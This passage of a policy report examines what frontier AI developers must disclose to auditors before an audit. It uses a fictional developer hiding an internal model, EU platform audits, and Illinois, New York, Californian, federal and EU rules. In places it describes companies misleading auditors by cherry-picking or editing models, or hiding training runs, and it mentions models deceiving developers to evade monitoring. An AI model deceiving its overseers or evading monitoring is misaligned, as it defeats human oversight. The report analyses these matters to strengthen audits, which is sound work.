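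Platforms must explain their relevant algorithms before the audit, but EY stated in its YouTube report that it expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. All three firms had a legal right to the information but did not use it to judge the most important systems, so a disclosure rule cannot ensure that a cautious auditor will assess more.

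This matters for AI because frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks. If Northmere told its auditor that a model needs no new safety test unless its compute has grown tenfold, a cautious auditor might check only that Northmere had followed its own rule. The facts on a pre-audit list carry less of this risk. For example, the date of Osprey's last test doesn't depend on what Northmere considers an adequate test.

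### What changed in the second round

The second round of reports came out in late 2025. Albert found that only two of the original nineteen, AliExpress and X, had changed auditors. X had declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission is investigating.

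*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) follows that advice by withholding conclusions on ten provisions under investigation, including three on which FTI had reached negative conclusions.

| X's duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Handle reports of illegal content diligently | No conclusion: X withheld its policies | No conclusion: under investigation |
| Avoid manipulative design | Negative | No conclusion: under investigation |
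| Consider specified causes of risk, such as recommendation algorithms | Negative | No conclusion: under investigation |
| Reduce the risks it has identified | Negative | No conclusion: under investigation |
| Keep the documents behind risk assessments | No conclusion: FTI could not verify this | Favourable |
| Cooperate with the auditor | Not on FTI's list | Favourable |

In the first row, the stated reason for giving no conclusion changed between audits. In 2024 it was that X had refused to provide a list of its policies. A year later BDO cited circumstances beyond X's control, so readers can't tell whether X would have provided the list this time. "Favourable" in the table means either positive or positive with comments. BDO wrote that, without the ten provisions under investigation, its overall opinion would have been positive with comments, so it can't have reached a negative conclusion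 on anything else.

The change on documents may reflect a real improvement or a more lenient auditor. FTI had recommended that X index them, which supports the first explanation. One would have to compare the two auditors' evidence to know, but Albert notes that researchers have consistently found the auditors' descriptions of their evidence vague.

KPMG (2026) calculated that the industry's share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second rounds, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Positive conclusions with comments made up the rest in both rounds, so the figures apparently exclude conclusions that auditors withheld. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with a withheld one, as happened three times at X, the figures improve even though the platform may have changed nothing. KPMG is also one of the auditors and has an interest in showing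 that the system works.

Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion, so the auditors did find faults despite their caution. If the 2026 round keeps to the same timetable, its reports should appear towards the end of the year, and they will show whether auditors are still withholding conclusions in a third year.

### Banks, medicine factories and weapons inspections

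The platform audits are only a few years old. Bank examiners, medicine inspectors and arms-control inspectors have used advance disclosure for much longer, and their systems are more thorough.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | When | How it stays current | Whether inspectors can look beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bank's answers to a request letter | Government examiners | Usually before they arrive | A new letter for each examination, and quarterly financial reports in between | Yes, into all the bank's affairs |
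| Medicine manufacturer's site master file | Government inspectors | The company keeps it ready, and inspectors normally read it before a visit | Regular review, with an edition number and a review date | Yes, including on unannounced visits |
| State's nuclear declaration | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Within 180 days of accepting the agency's stricter rules | Updates every year | Yes, often at 24 hours' notice |
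| State's chemical-weapons declaration | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Within 30 days of joining the treaty | Yearly reports on past and planned activities | At undeclared sites, generally only if another member state asks |

A bank request letter is auditor-led in form, since the examiners write it. It typically asks for organisation charts, board minutes, lists of loans and internal audit reports. The examiners adapt a standard letter to the bank's size and risks, so many of the items are the same from bank to bank.

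Examiners can write a good letter because they already know a lot about the bank. They have the files from earlier examinations and the bank's quarterly reports, which follow a common format and which its directors have to attest. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site all year. Section 481 of title 12 of the United States Code also allows an examiner of a national bank to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". A bank therefore gains little by answering the letter narrowly. An AI auditor could easily copy the letter, but it wouldn't have the years of files or the power to look at everything.

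The site master file covers a largely fixed list of topics: a medicine factory's activities, quality system, staff, buildings and equipment. European rules on good manufacturing practice require manufacturers to have one, whether or not an inspection is coming. Guidance from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a group of national inspectorates, recommends using simple plans and diagrams rather than long descriptions. It also recommends keeping the file to about 25 to 30 pages plus appendices, which is short enough for an inspector to read before the visit.

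Two of its details would suit AI developers well. The organisation chart can show posts and titles instead of names, which gives an inspector most of what they need. If a manufacturer keeps records off site, the file should state which records they are, the address of the archive and roughly how long it takes to retrieve them. Retrieval times would matter a great deal in a three-week AI audit, because an auditor who learned on the first day that old training logs take ten days to restore could order them at once.

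Arms control inspectors have the most experience with incomplete declarations. Before 1991 the IAEA's inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. In Iraq, careful checks revealed very little about what was missing from the country's declaration, and after the Gulf War the inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had regularly visited.

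The agency's Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept, was largely a response to this. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors must not verify all of this "mechanistically or systematically", but they can visit places selectively to check that nothing is undeclared. Inspectors already at a site may need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there.

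The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors less freedom to act on their own. They routinely inspect declared plants, and facility staff brief them for up to three hours before they begin. But a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared place needs a request from another member state. Governments have been very reluctant to request one, presumably because doing so amounts to a public accusation. An AI law that let auditors look beyond what a developer had declared only after a formal accusation might have the same problem.

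### What AI developers could copy

The timing rule for platforms would work for AI with little change, because it doesn't depend on agreement about how safe a model should be. A developer could also keep its list as a site master file, with an edition number and a next review date. Northmere would then have issued a new edition when its researchers started using Osprey on 23 March, and an auditor arriving in April could have compared it with the old one.

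To cover AI developers, the law would need different wording about scope. The word "relevant" works reasonably well for a named platform, but an AI developer's most important system may be one that nobody outside has heard of. The nuclear rule is a better model because the state has to describe every building on a site, not only those it considers relevant to an inspector. The equivalent for a developer would be to describe every model that meets a fixed definition and every large computing cluster.

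Other features depend on settled standards. A medicine inspector knows what a proper factory contains, so they would immediately notice if a file listed no quality-control laboratory. But an auditor who reads that Northmere ran nine tests on Osprey has no agreed number of tests to compare that with. The list can still show that Osprey exists, who approved it and where its test results are. Auditors must judge separately whether the testing was good enough, and the platform audits suggest that without outside standards they will probably rely on the developer's own benchmarks.

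Nuclear inspectors can also swab a site for traces of uranium. AI auditors lack this kind of physical evidence, because someone can copy a model's weights to another machine without leaving anything visible in the building. The nearest substitute is perhaps to compare a cluster's capacity with the listed training runs, as Northmere's auditor did.

The lack of a permanent inspectorate may be easier to work around. Unlike a bank, which can't replace its examiners, X could replace FTI after a critical report. The Commission's rules reduce this problem somewhat by requiring a new auditor to take information from earlier audits into account. An AI law could also give each new auditor every earlier edition of the developer's list and the previous auditor's record of what the developer refused to provide. A public body could keep these records if it had secure enough storage. If Northmere hired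 a more agreeable auditor, that auditor would still find Osprey in last year's edition and would have to ask what happened to it.

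## What frontier AI laws and bills require before an audit

The EU makes large platforms describe their departments, computer systems and data to an auditor before the audit begins. As of the end of 2026, none of the main AI laws and bills makes frontier developers do this. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationally, but under both, the auditor has to ask for the information it needs. Most of what developers must disclose without being asked goes to a government office or the public, and these filings contain more about who owns the company than about who runs its models.

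### What Illinois will learn in 2027

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026) calls Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose comprehensive safety and transparency rules on developers of the most powerful AI systems. Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit.

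Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company that used its best models only internally might have too little revenue to qualify.

The Illinois legislation counts the computing used for a model's original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Osprey, the internal model of the fictional developer Northmere, had a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, which alone would leave it outside the legislation. If Northmere had built Osprey by further training an earlier model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and Osprey would be covered. An outsider can't tell whether Osprey is covered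 without knowing which model, if any, it was built from.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in Illinois
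- its owners: for a privately held company, everyone with a stake of 5% or more now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one, current holders of 50% or more
- the name and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact

The company has to renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owner. A change of owner triggers a new statement even though none of the four items requires the company to say which models it has.

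The ownership list has some use in an audit. The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the list could reveal a link through a large shareholder. The three contacts are less helpful. The first contact's job is to receive inquiries about the Act from the agency and other government bodies, so Northmere could properly name a lobbyist and two lawyers who know nothing about Osprey. The head of research knows about Osprey, having approved its internal use, but Northmere doesn't have to name that person to anyone.

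In a lawsuit, Rule 26 requires parties to name people with knowledge, rather than a point of contact. A point of contact can pass a question to the right colleague, but only after someone has thought to ask it.

It isn't clear whether the agency could require more. The Illinois General Assembly provided that the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", on a form that the agency designs, so the agency could try to add an inventory of models and log stores. A developer would probably reply that the four listed items all concern the company's identity and that legislators did not mean to authorise a demand for its technical records.

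The Act exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and the auditor's working papers from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so an inventory filed as part of one could be withheld from the public only under that law's general exemptions. The agency would also have no duty to give the inventory to the company's auditor, so the legislature would still have to connect the filing to the audit.

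### Quarterly summaries and other reports

A large frontier developer must also send the agency a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule in writing. The Act gives no separate start date for the summaries, so they presumably begin when it takes effect, which LegiScan lists as 1 January 2027. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create certain weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

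This is the closest Illinois comes to making developers disclose internal models without being asked. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they have done. If Northmere has never assessed Osprey's internal use, it has nothing to summarise, and if it has assessed five models together, the summary need not name each one. Leaving a model out in these ways may get harder from 2028, when the company must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

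Developers must publish a report each time they deploy a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report covers the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The Illinois General Assembly defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so Northmere would not have to report on a model that only its own researchers use.

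A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the agency and the state attorney general. The report must state the date, what happened and why the incident qualifies. A theft of model weights or a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers therefore do not have to report the near misses that an auditor would most like to sample.

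### What the Illinois auditor can see in 2028

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on the same day, so an auditor in January 2028 would find almost no conduct to compare with the framework. The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. The Act does not require an audit of the disclosure statement, which is in another section.

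The Illinois Act requires the developer to give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act sets no deadline for providing this access and appoints nobody to settle disputes over what is necessary.

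Even so, an auditor could make a strong case for seeing an inventory of models. The framework has to apply to all of the company's frontier models. To check that it does, the auditor needs each model's compute and parent model to work out which ones exceed the threshold. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor would almost certainly need an organisation chart to write that assessment.

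The word "materials" is the weak point because it most naturally means documents and records that already exist. If Northmere had never compiled an inventory, it could argue that a right to see materials doesn't oblige it to write one. A fixed list avoids this argument because the company has a duty to produce the list.

The Act doesn't mention interviews either. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they raise concerns with the agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. This list doesn't include the auditor, so an engineer who told the auditor about an unlisted model would have to look for protection in other laws or in the company's own policies.

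The Act requires a developer to inform these people of their rights, and one way to do so is a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges. A developer that uses this method will have a record of the employees closest to the most serious risks, and the auditor could ask for that record to find them.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with the state by filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and Illinois's version follows the same pattern. New York doesn't require an independent audit. The state learns from registration which companies to ask, but not which models they have, such as Northmere's Osprey.

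California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each frontier model when they release it, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require registration or an audit. Illinois adopted much of this scheme and added an audit, so a developer that already complies in California will have many of the documents an Illinois auditor would read first.

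Three other Californian measures regulate auditors more than the companies they audit. SB 813 covers private organisations that would verify AI developers with the state's approval, AB 1405 covers the enrolment and conduct of AI auditors, and Executive Order N-9-26 has a similar emphasis. Such rules could address some of the developers' objections to disclosure, for example by requiring every auditor to keep client information confidential, as accountants must.

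### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a two-tier national system. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Illinois but also takes into account how much a company spends on AI.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
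| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The lower revenue limit and the spending test would cover some companies that invest heavily while selling little. They are better suited to internal deployment than Illinois's test, which depends only on revenue once a company has trained a large enough model.

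The bill would require large developers to register a year after enactment. Their statement would cover the same four subjects as in Illinois, including offices anywhere in the United States. The Commerce Department could prescribe the statement's form, but the bill lacks Illinois's reference to all the information the agency requires, so officials would have less room to add an inventory. Developers would also send the department quarterly summaries of their assessments of internal use.

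The yearly auditor would have a clearer right of access than in Illinois, with "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. Because this includes personnel and systems, an auditor could insist on interviewing Northmere's head of research or examining Osprey itself. The word "timely" rules out a long delay but doesn't require the developer to send anything before the audit starts.

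The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would have the wider task of judging whether a company's safety measures are adequate, including for models used only internally. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, and would describe any material limits on its access. It would have the right to see people, records and systems "upon request".

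That wording is hard to reconcile with another duty, under which a senior person at the verifier would have to certify that each report "does not omit any material information". The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives that person no inventory on which to base the certification, so a careful verifier would demand one before signing.

There are also two ways to create a fixed list without changing the bill's text. First, the Commerce Department must write minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include an inventory at the start. Second, a verifier could put a standard opening request, covering people, systems and record locations, in the plan of its methods that it must submit for approval to get a licence. Once the department approved the plan, every client of that verifier would face the same request. The verifier can lose its licence if it departs from the plan in a way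 that materially impairs its work.

Officials might also have their own use for the inventory. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside a company. The order would have to identify the model, and by default it would also apply to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. To suspend Osprey, the Secretary would need to know that it existed, and to enforce the order fully, which models were derived from it.

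### The bill's prospects in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three sponsors from each party.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state rule requiring developers to give auditors a list of their models would almost certainly count as one. The bill covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, so Illinois's audit requirement would also be at risk, though lawyers could argue over whether an existing obligation is "new".

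On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on the summary. Under the revised version, a state could still add a pre-audit list to the federal minimum. The Illinois agency can designate a federal law as a substitute for the state Act, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

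Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as moving ahead without one. Unless both houses pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the states may move faster than Congress.

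Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His existing AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover Osprey.

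### A blueprint with government-assigned audits

ARI's blueprint of August 2026 would have the government assign the auditor, whereas Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose. Government assignment would prevent a company from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one, which X was free to do after its first platform audit.

The blueprint's quarterly filings on automated AI research would also tend to reveal the internal models that matter most, such as Osprey, which writes and merges training code. An auditor with the latest filing would start out knowing more about internal models than under any of the American laws, but would still need to ask where the job logs were and who had left the company.

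The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 promises independent auditors as well, but does not list what the companies must tell them.

### The European Commission's powers to ask

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require a yearly audit of general-purpose models. The European Commission regulates these models and can audit them itself. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information that month.

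The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Osprey, at 4 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed that threshold. However, these duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the Act, excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Northmere might claim that exception, but the Commission might answer that a model which merges the training code for Northmere's products is essential to them.

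For a model the Act covers, the developer must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training process and computing use, and give it to the Commission on request. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. Like the three contacts in Illinois, the representative is a contact by function, but must also keep a copy of the technical documentation for the authorities, so the Commission knows where at least one set of records is.

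Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any additional information necessary to assess whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, when it would be sensible to ask who keeps what information. The necessity test is stricter than the test for American tax inquiries, but the Commission might still meet it when requesting an inventory if it explained that it could not otherwise tell which models the Act covered.

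Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold another dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission sets the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how outside experts are selected, in separate procedural rules.

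These powers give the Commission deeper access than an Illinois auditor has, and it can use them without a contract with the developer. But the Commission has to make a request under both articles, and an evaluation concerns a particular model that the Commission has already identified.

### Which facts a developer owes unasked

The entries below are grouped by the three kinds of facts an auditor needs at the start. "On request" means the auditor or regulator has a right to information that it can show is necessary.

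| Law or bill | Independent audit | Key personnel | Systems | Data locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Unasked: owners and three contacts, to the state. On request: records of who decides | Unasked: released models, to the public; summaries of internal-use assessments, to the state. On request: other models | On request |
| New York RAISE Act, registration | None | Unasked: owners and contacts, to the state | Not part of registration | Not part of registration |
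| California SB 53 | None | No list of staff | Unasked: released models, to the public; summaries of internal-use assessments, to the state | Nowhere |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Unasked: owners and three contacts, to the government. On request: interviews | Unasked: as in Illinois. On request: access to systems | On request |
| EU AI Act | None, but the Commission can evaluate models | Unasked: a representative, for developers outside the EU. On request: other staff | Unasked: notice of the most powerful models on the EU market. On request: documentation and model access | Unasked: the representative holds the technical documentation. On request: the rest |

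In the first column of facts, the only people developers must identify without being asked are owners and contacts. No text in the table requires developers to volunteer the names of people who approved a model, ran its safety tests or recently left one of those posts. The requirements in the systems column are better, because regulators have begun to ask about internal use. But even there, developers only have to volunteer a notice about a model on the market or a summary of a risk assessment, not an inventory of their systems.

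Where auditors are entitled to information only on request, they could still get much of what is on the list by starting every audit with the same standard request. In Illinois, they would have to show that each item is reasonably necessary, which could take weeks.

Even an auditor who asked good questions would struggle to get some facts in time. None of these texts requires a developer to disclose, before an audit starts, how long it keeps its logs, or to stop deleting them while it waits for the audit. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and any text they redact from a published document for five years. Neither rule covers the raw records of what a model did. Suppose Northmere qualified as a large frontier developer, hired its auditor at the start of December 2028, and still deleted the job logs for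 its training cluster after 90 days. By the time the auditor could ask for them, the logs for January to August would be gone.

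## How omissions from a disclosure are found and punished

A sceptic would say that a list written by the audited company shows only what the company chooses to show. If Northmere, the fictional developer, had left out both its internal model, Osprey, and cluster C, where it trained the model, every other entry would still have been accurate.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish the precision of a company's description of its training data (whether the company used the data it named) from its recall (whether it named all the data it used). Researchers can test precision, for example by comparing the probability that the model assigns to the disclosed text with the probability it assigns to text from elsewhere. Recall is much harder to test because the tester has to know which missing data to look for. An inventory of models has the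 same problem, since an auditor can confirm that a listed model exists by using it, but can't confirm in this way that no model is missing from the list.

### How an accurate disclosure can mislead

A company can also mislead an auditor without omitting any item the auditor asked for. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Models with almost the same accuracy often disagree about individual cases, so in soft manipulation a company trains many such models and keeps the one whose answers suit it. In hard manipulation, the company edits the parameters of a finished model to change particular answers.

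Researchers tested soft manipulation on four public datasets about credit, income and criminal rearrest. For each dataset, they trained more than 2,000 versions of a model and kept those whose error was no more than 1% worse than that of an honestly chosen model. For 38.4% of the defendants in the rearrest data, at least one of the kept models gave the opposite decision. The share was 48.5% in a small German credit dataset and 4.6% in the income data. Requiring the models to do well on several measures at once cut the rearrest figure to 22.9%.

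| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the ability to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, and a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

In the third row, the auditor can retrain the chosen model from the disclosed code and get the same result. Everything disclosed about that model is true, but the auditor doesn't know about the models the company rejected. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found that none of the fields these documents cover requires a company to register its plan in advance.

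These were small decision models, so the percentages are not evidence about frontier AI. But the method would be easy to copy. Northmere could test Osprey under a dozen set-ups, report only the one in which it behaved best and describe that test accurately. If the list had to cover abandoned tests, Northmere would have to disclose the other eleven. Northmere could make that entry easier to check by recording each test before running it.

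Chou and colleagues assume that companies would rather describe something vaguely than risk a penalty for lying. If so, drafters should word a disclosure list so that a company can't hide Osprey without making a false statement. Drafters should also limit what counts as an entry, because a developer could hide one important model among thousands of trivial ones. Shen and colleagues note a similar problem with food labels: American producers began reporting sesame more often after it became a labelled allergen, because they were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting.

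### A signed statement of completeness

In court, the main penalty for not disclosing evidence is losing the right to use it. That gives Northmere no reason to reveal Osprey, so an audit rule needs other penalties. These are easier to impose if the company has made a false statement.

A company that leaves an item off a list has not necessarily said anything false, unless it has also said that the list is complete. Northmere's list should therefore end with a signed statement, for example:

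"This list includes every model that meets the definition and that anyone at Northmere used between 1 January and 5 April. We searched the model registry, the job scheduler and the access records for all three clusters."

Auditors call formal statements of this kind written representations. Brundage and colleagues let auditors rely heavily on them at the lowest assurance level, but from the second level up they expect auditors to base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. A signed statement can't replace that evidence, but if an unlisted model turns up later, the auditor can show that the statement was false and identify who signed it.

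The signed statement should describe the search behind it, because a manager may sign without asking anyone. Northmere's head of research might not know that one team had copied Osprey and trained the copy further. If the statement describes the search, the auditor can see that nobody asked that team. Northmere should also have the manager of the clusters sign, since that person knows which jobs ran. Hiding a large model would then probably require two people to lie or ignore the omission.

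### Refusals and what the auditor can conclude

Sometimes the auditor knows that something is missing because the company has refused to provide it. Financial auditors have standard responses to this. XRB's New Zealand edition of International Standard on Auditing 705 lists three kinds of modified opinion: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion. An adverse opinion means that the auditor has found the accounts to be seriously wrong. An auditor that couldn't get enough evidence gives either a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

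In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for the effects of the matter" that it names, in the words of the American standard quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (2020). In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. IRBA's South African edition of *ISA 705 Revised* requires a disclaimer when errors that the auditor couldn't detect might be both material and pervasive. According to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), effects are pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, they extend beyond specific items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding.

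This distinction would work well in an AI audit. If Northmere listed the job logs for cluster C but refused access to them, the auditor would know roughly what it was missing and could qualify its opinion. If Northmere refused to list its models at all, the auditor could not tell how much it was missing and should disclaim any opinion on the company as a whole.

Before doing either, an auditor following ISA 705 must ask management to lift the restriction and, if management refuses, normally tell the board. Northmere's directors would then learn of the refusal before the public did, and some might hear about Osprey for the first time. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which covers audits of American public companies, the auditor's report should also give the reasons for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

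Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which means assuming that the missing information is unfavourable. They cite the auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but a disclaimer of opinion under those standards is milder, because it means only that the auditor can't tell. When X refused to list its content policies in its first platform audit, its auditor reached no conclusion on that duty. An adverse inference would have led to a negative conclusion. This seems better when a company has no good reason to refuse, because a company with bad news to hide may well prefer no conclusion.

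An auditor should infer from withheld records only what those records could have shown. If Northmere withheld the job logs for cluster C, the auditor could reasonably assume that an unlisted training run had used the capacity that the listed runs don't account for, but not that the resulting model could design weapons. The auditor can draw an inference only from a refusal it knows about, so this approach doesn't help if Northmere never mentioned the cluster.

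### Fines for false statements

The Illinois Act on AI audits contains two penalties for false statements. Under one, a company that gives false information in its yearly disclosure statement to the state may have to pay $1,000 for each day it leaves the information uncorrected. That statement covers owners, offices and contacts, so this penalty wouldn't apply to an omitted model unless the state agency managed to add an inventory of models to the form.

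The Illinois General Assembly set a higher penalty for a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its own safety framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

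This wording is not limited to published statements, so it could apparently cover what a developer tells its auditor. Suppose the Act covered both Northmere and Osprey, and Northmere signed a statement of completeness while hiding the model. The attorney general could argue that Northmere had made a misleading statement about how it managed risk. Without the signature, Northmere could reply that it had never claimed to list everything. A signer who had not searched would also struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

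The Act's fines are small for the companies it covers. These companies have yearly revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue.

California's training-data law is weaker still. Shen and colleagues explain that the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking certain transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. They add that a truthful disclosure may help a copyright owner sue, so a developer could rationally keep quiet and accept the small penalty. Higher fines would address part of this problem, and limiting what claimants can do with a pre-audit list would address another part by reducing the legal risk of telling the truth.

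### Reports by employees

An employee may know about an omission that no auditor would find. At Northmere, 140 researchers use Osprey and would notice its absence if they saw the list. The Illinois Act protects whistleblowers who manage the most serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Most of the 140 researchers probably don't manage those risks and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

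Leaving a model off an auditor's list isn't by itself a breach of the Illinois Act. If the company also stated that the list was complete, an engineer who knew this was false would have better grounds to believe that the company had broken the rule on misleading statements. But the list is confidential, so the engineer may never see it. Northmere could solve this by showing all research staff the statement and the definition of a model, and showing each team the entries for the models it uses.

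Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties for whistleblowers, which at the highest assurance level would cover reports of unaccounted compute. A bounty might persuade someone to report an omission when they would otherwise stay silent, but it could attract weak accusations, so the auditor would need time to check them.

### Compute accounting

Financial auditors don't rely only on a client's own records. PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" here means auditing interpretation) mentions two common checks: observing the physical inventory and asking debtors directly what they owe. An AI auditor needs similar checks that work even if the company has left something off its list.

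Compute accounting means tracking a company's use of computing power to check that the company used it as described. Northmere's auditor did a rough version when it compared cluster C's capacity with the two listed training runs. It assumed that the chips achieved 40% of their maximum speed, which left 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained. The result is very sensitive to that assumption:

| Share of maximum speed | Capacity over 90 days | Listed runs | Unexplained |
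|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

If the true figure were 50% and Northmere claimed 30%, it could hide a run more than three-quarters the size of Osprey's. An auditor working from total capacity can therefore find only very large gaps, unless it can measure the chips' speed itself.

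Developers may eventually be able to prove cryptographically how they trained a model. But Chou and colleagues point out that existing methods certify only that a training run could have produced the model, not that the developer carried out no other runs.

### Billing and access records

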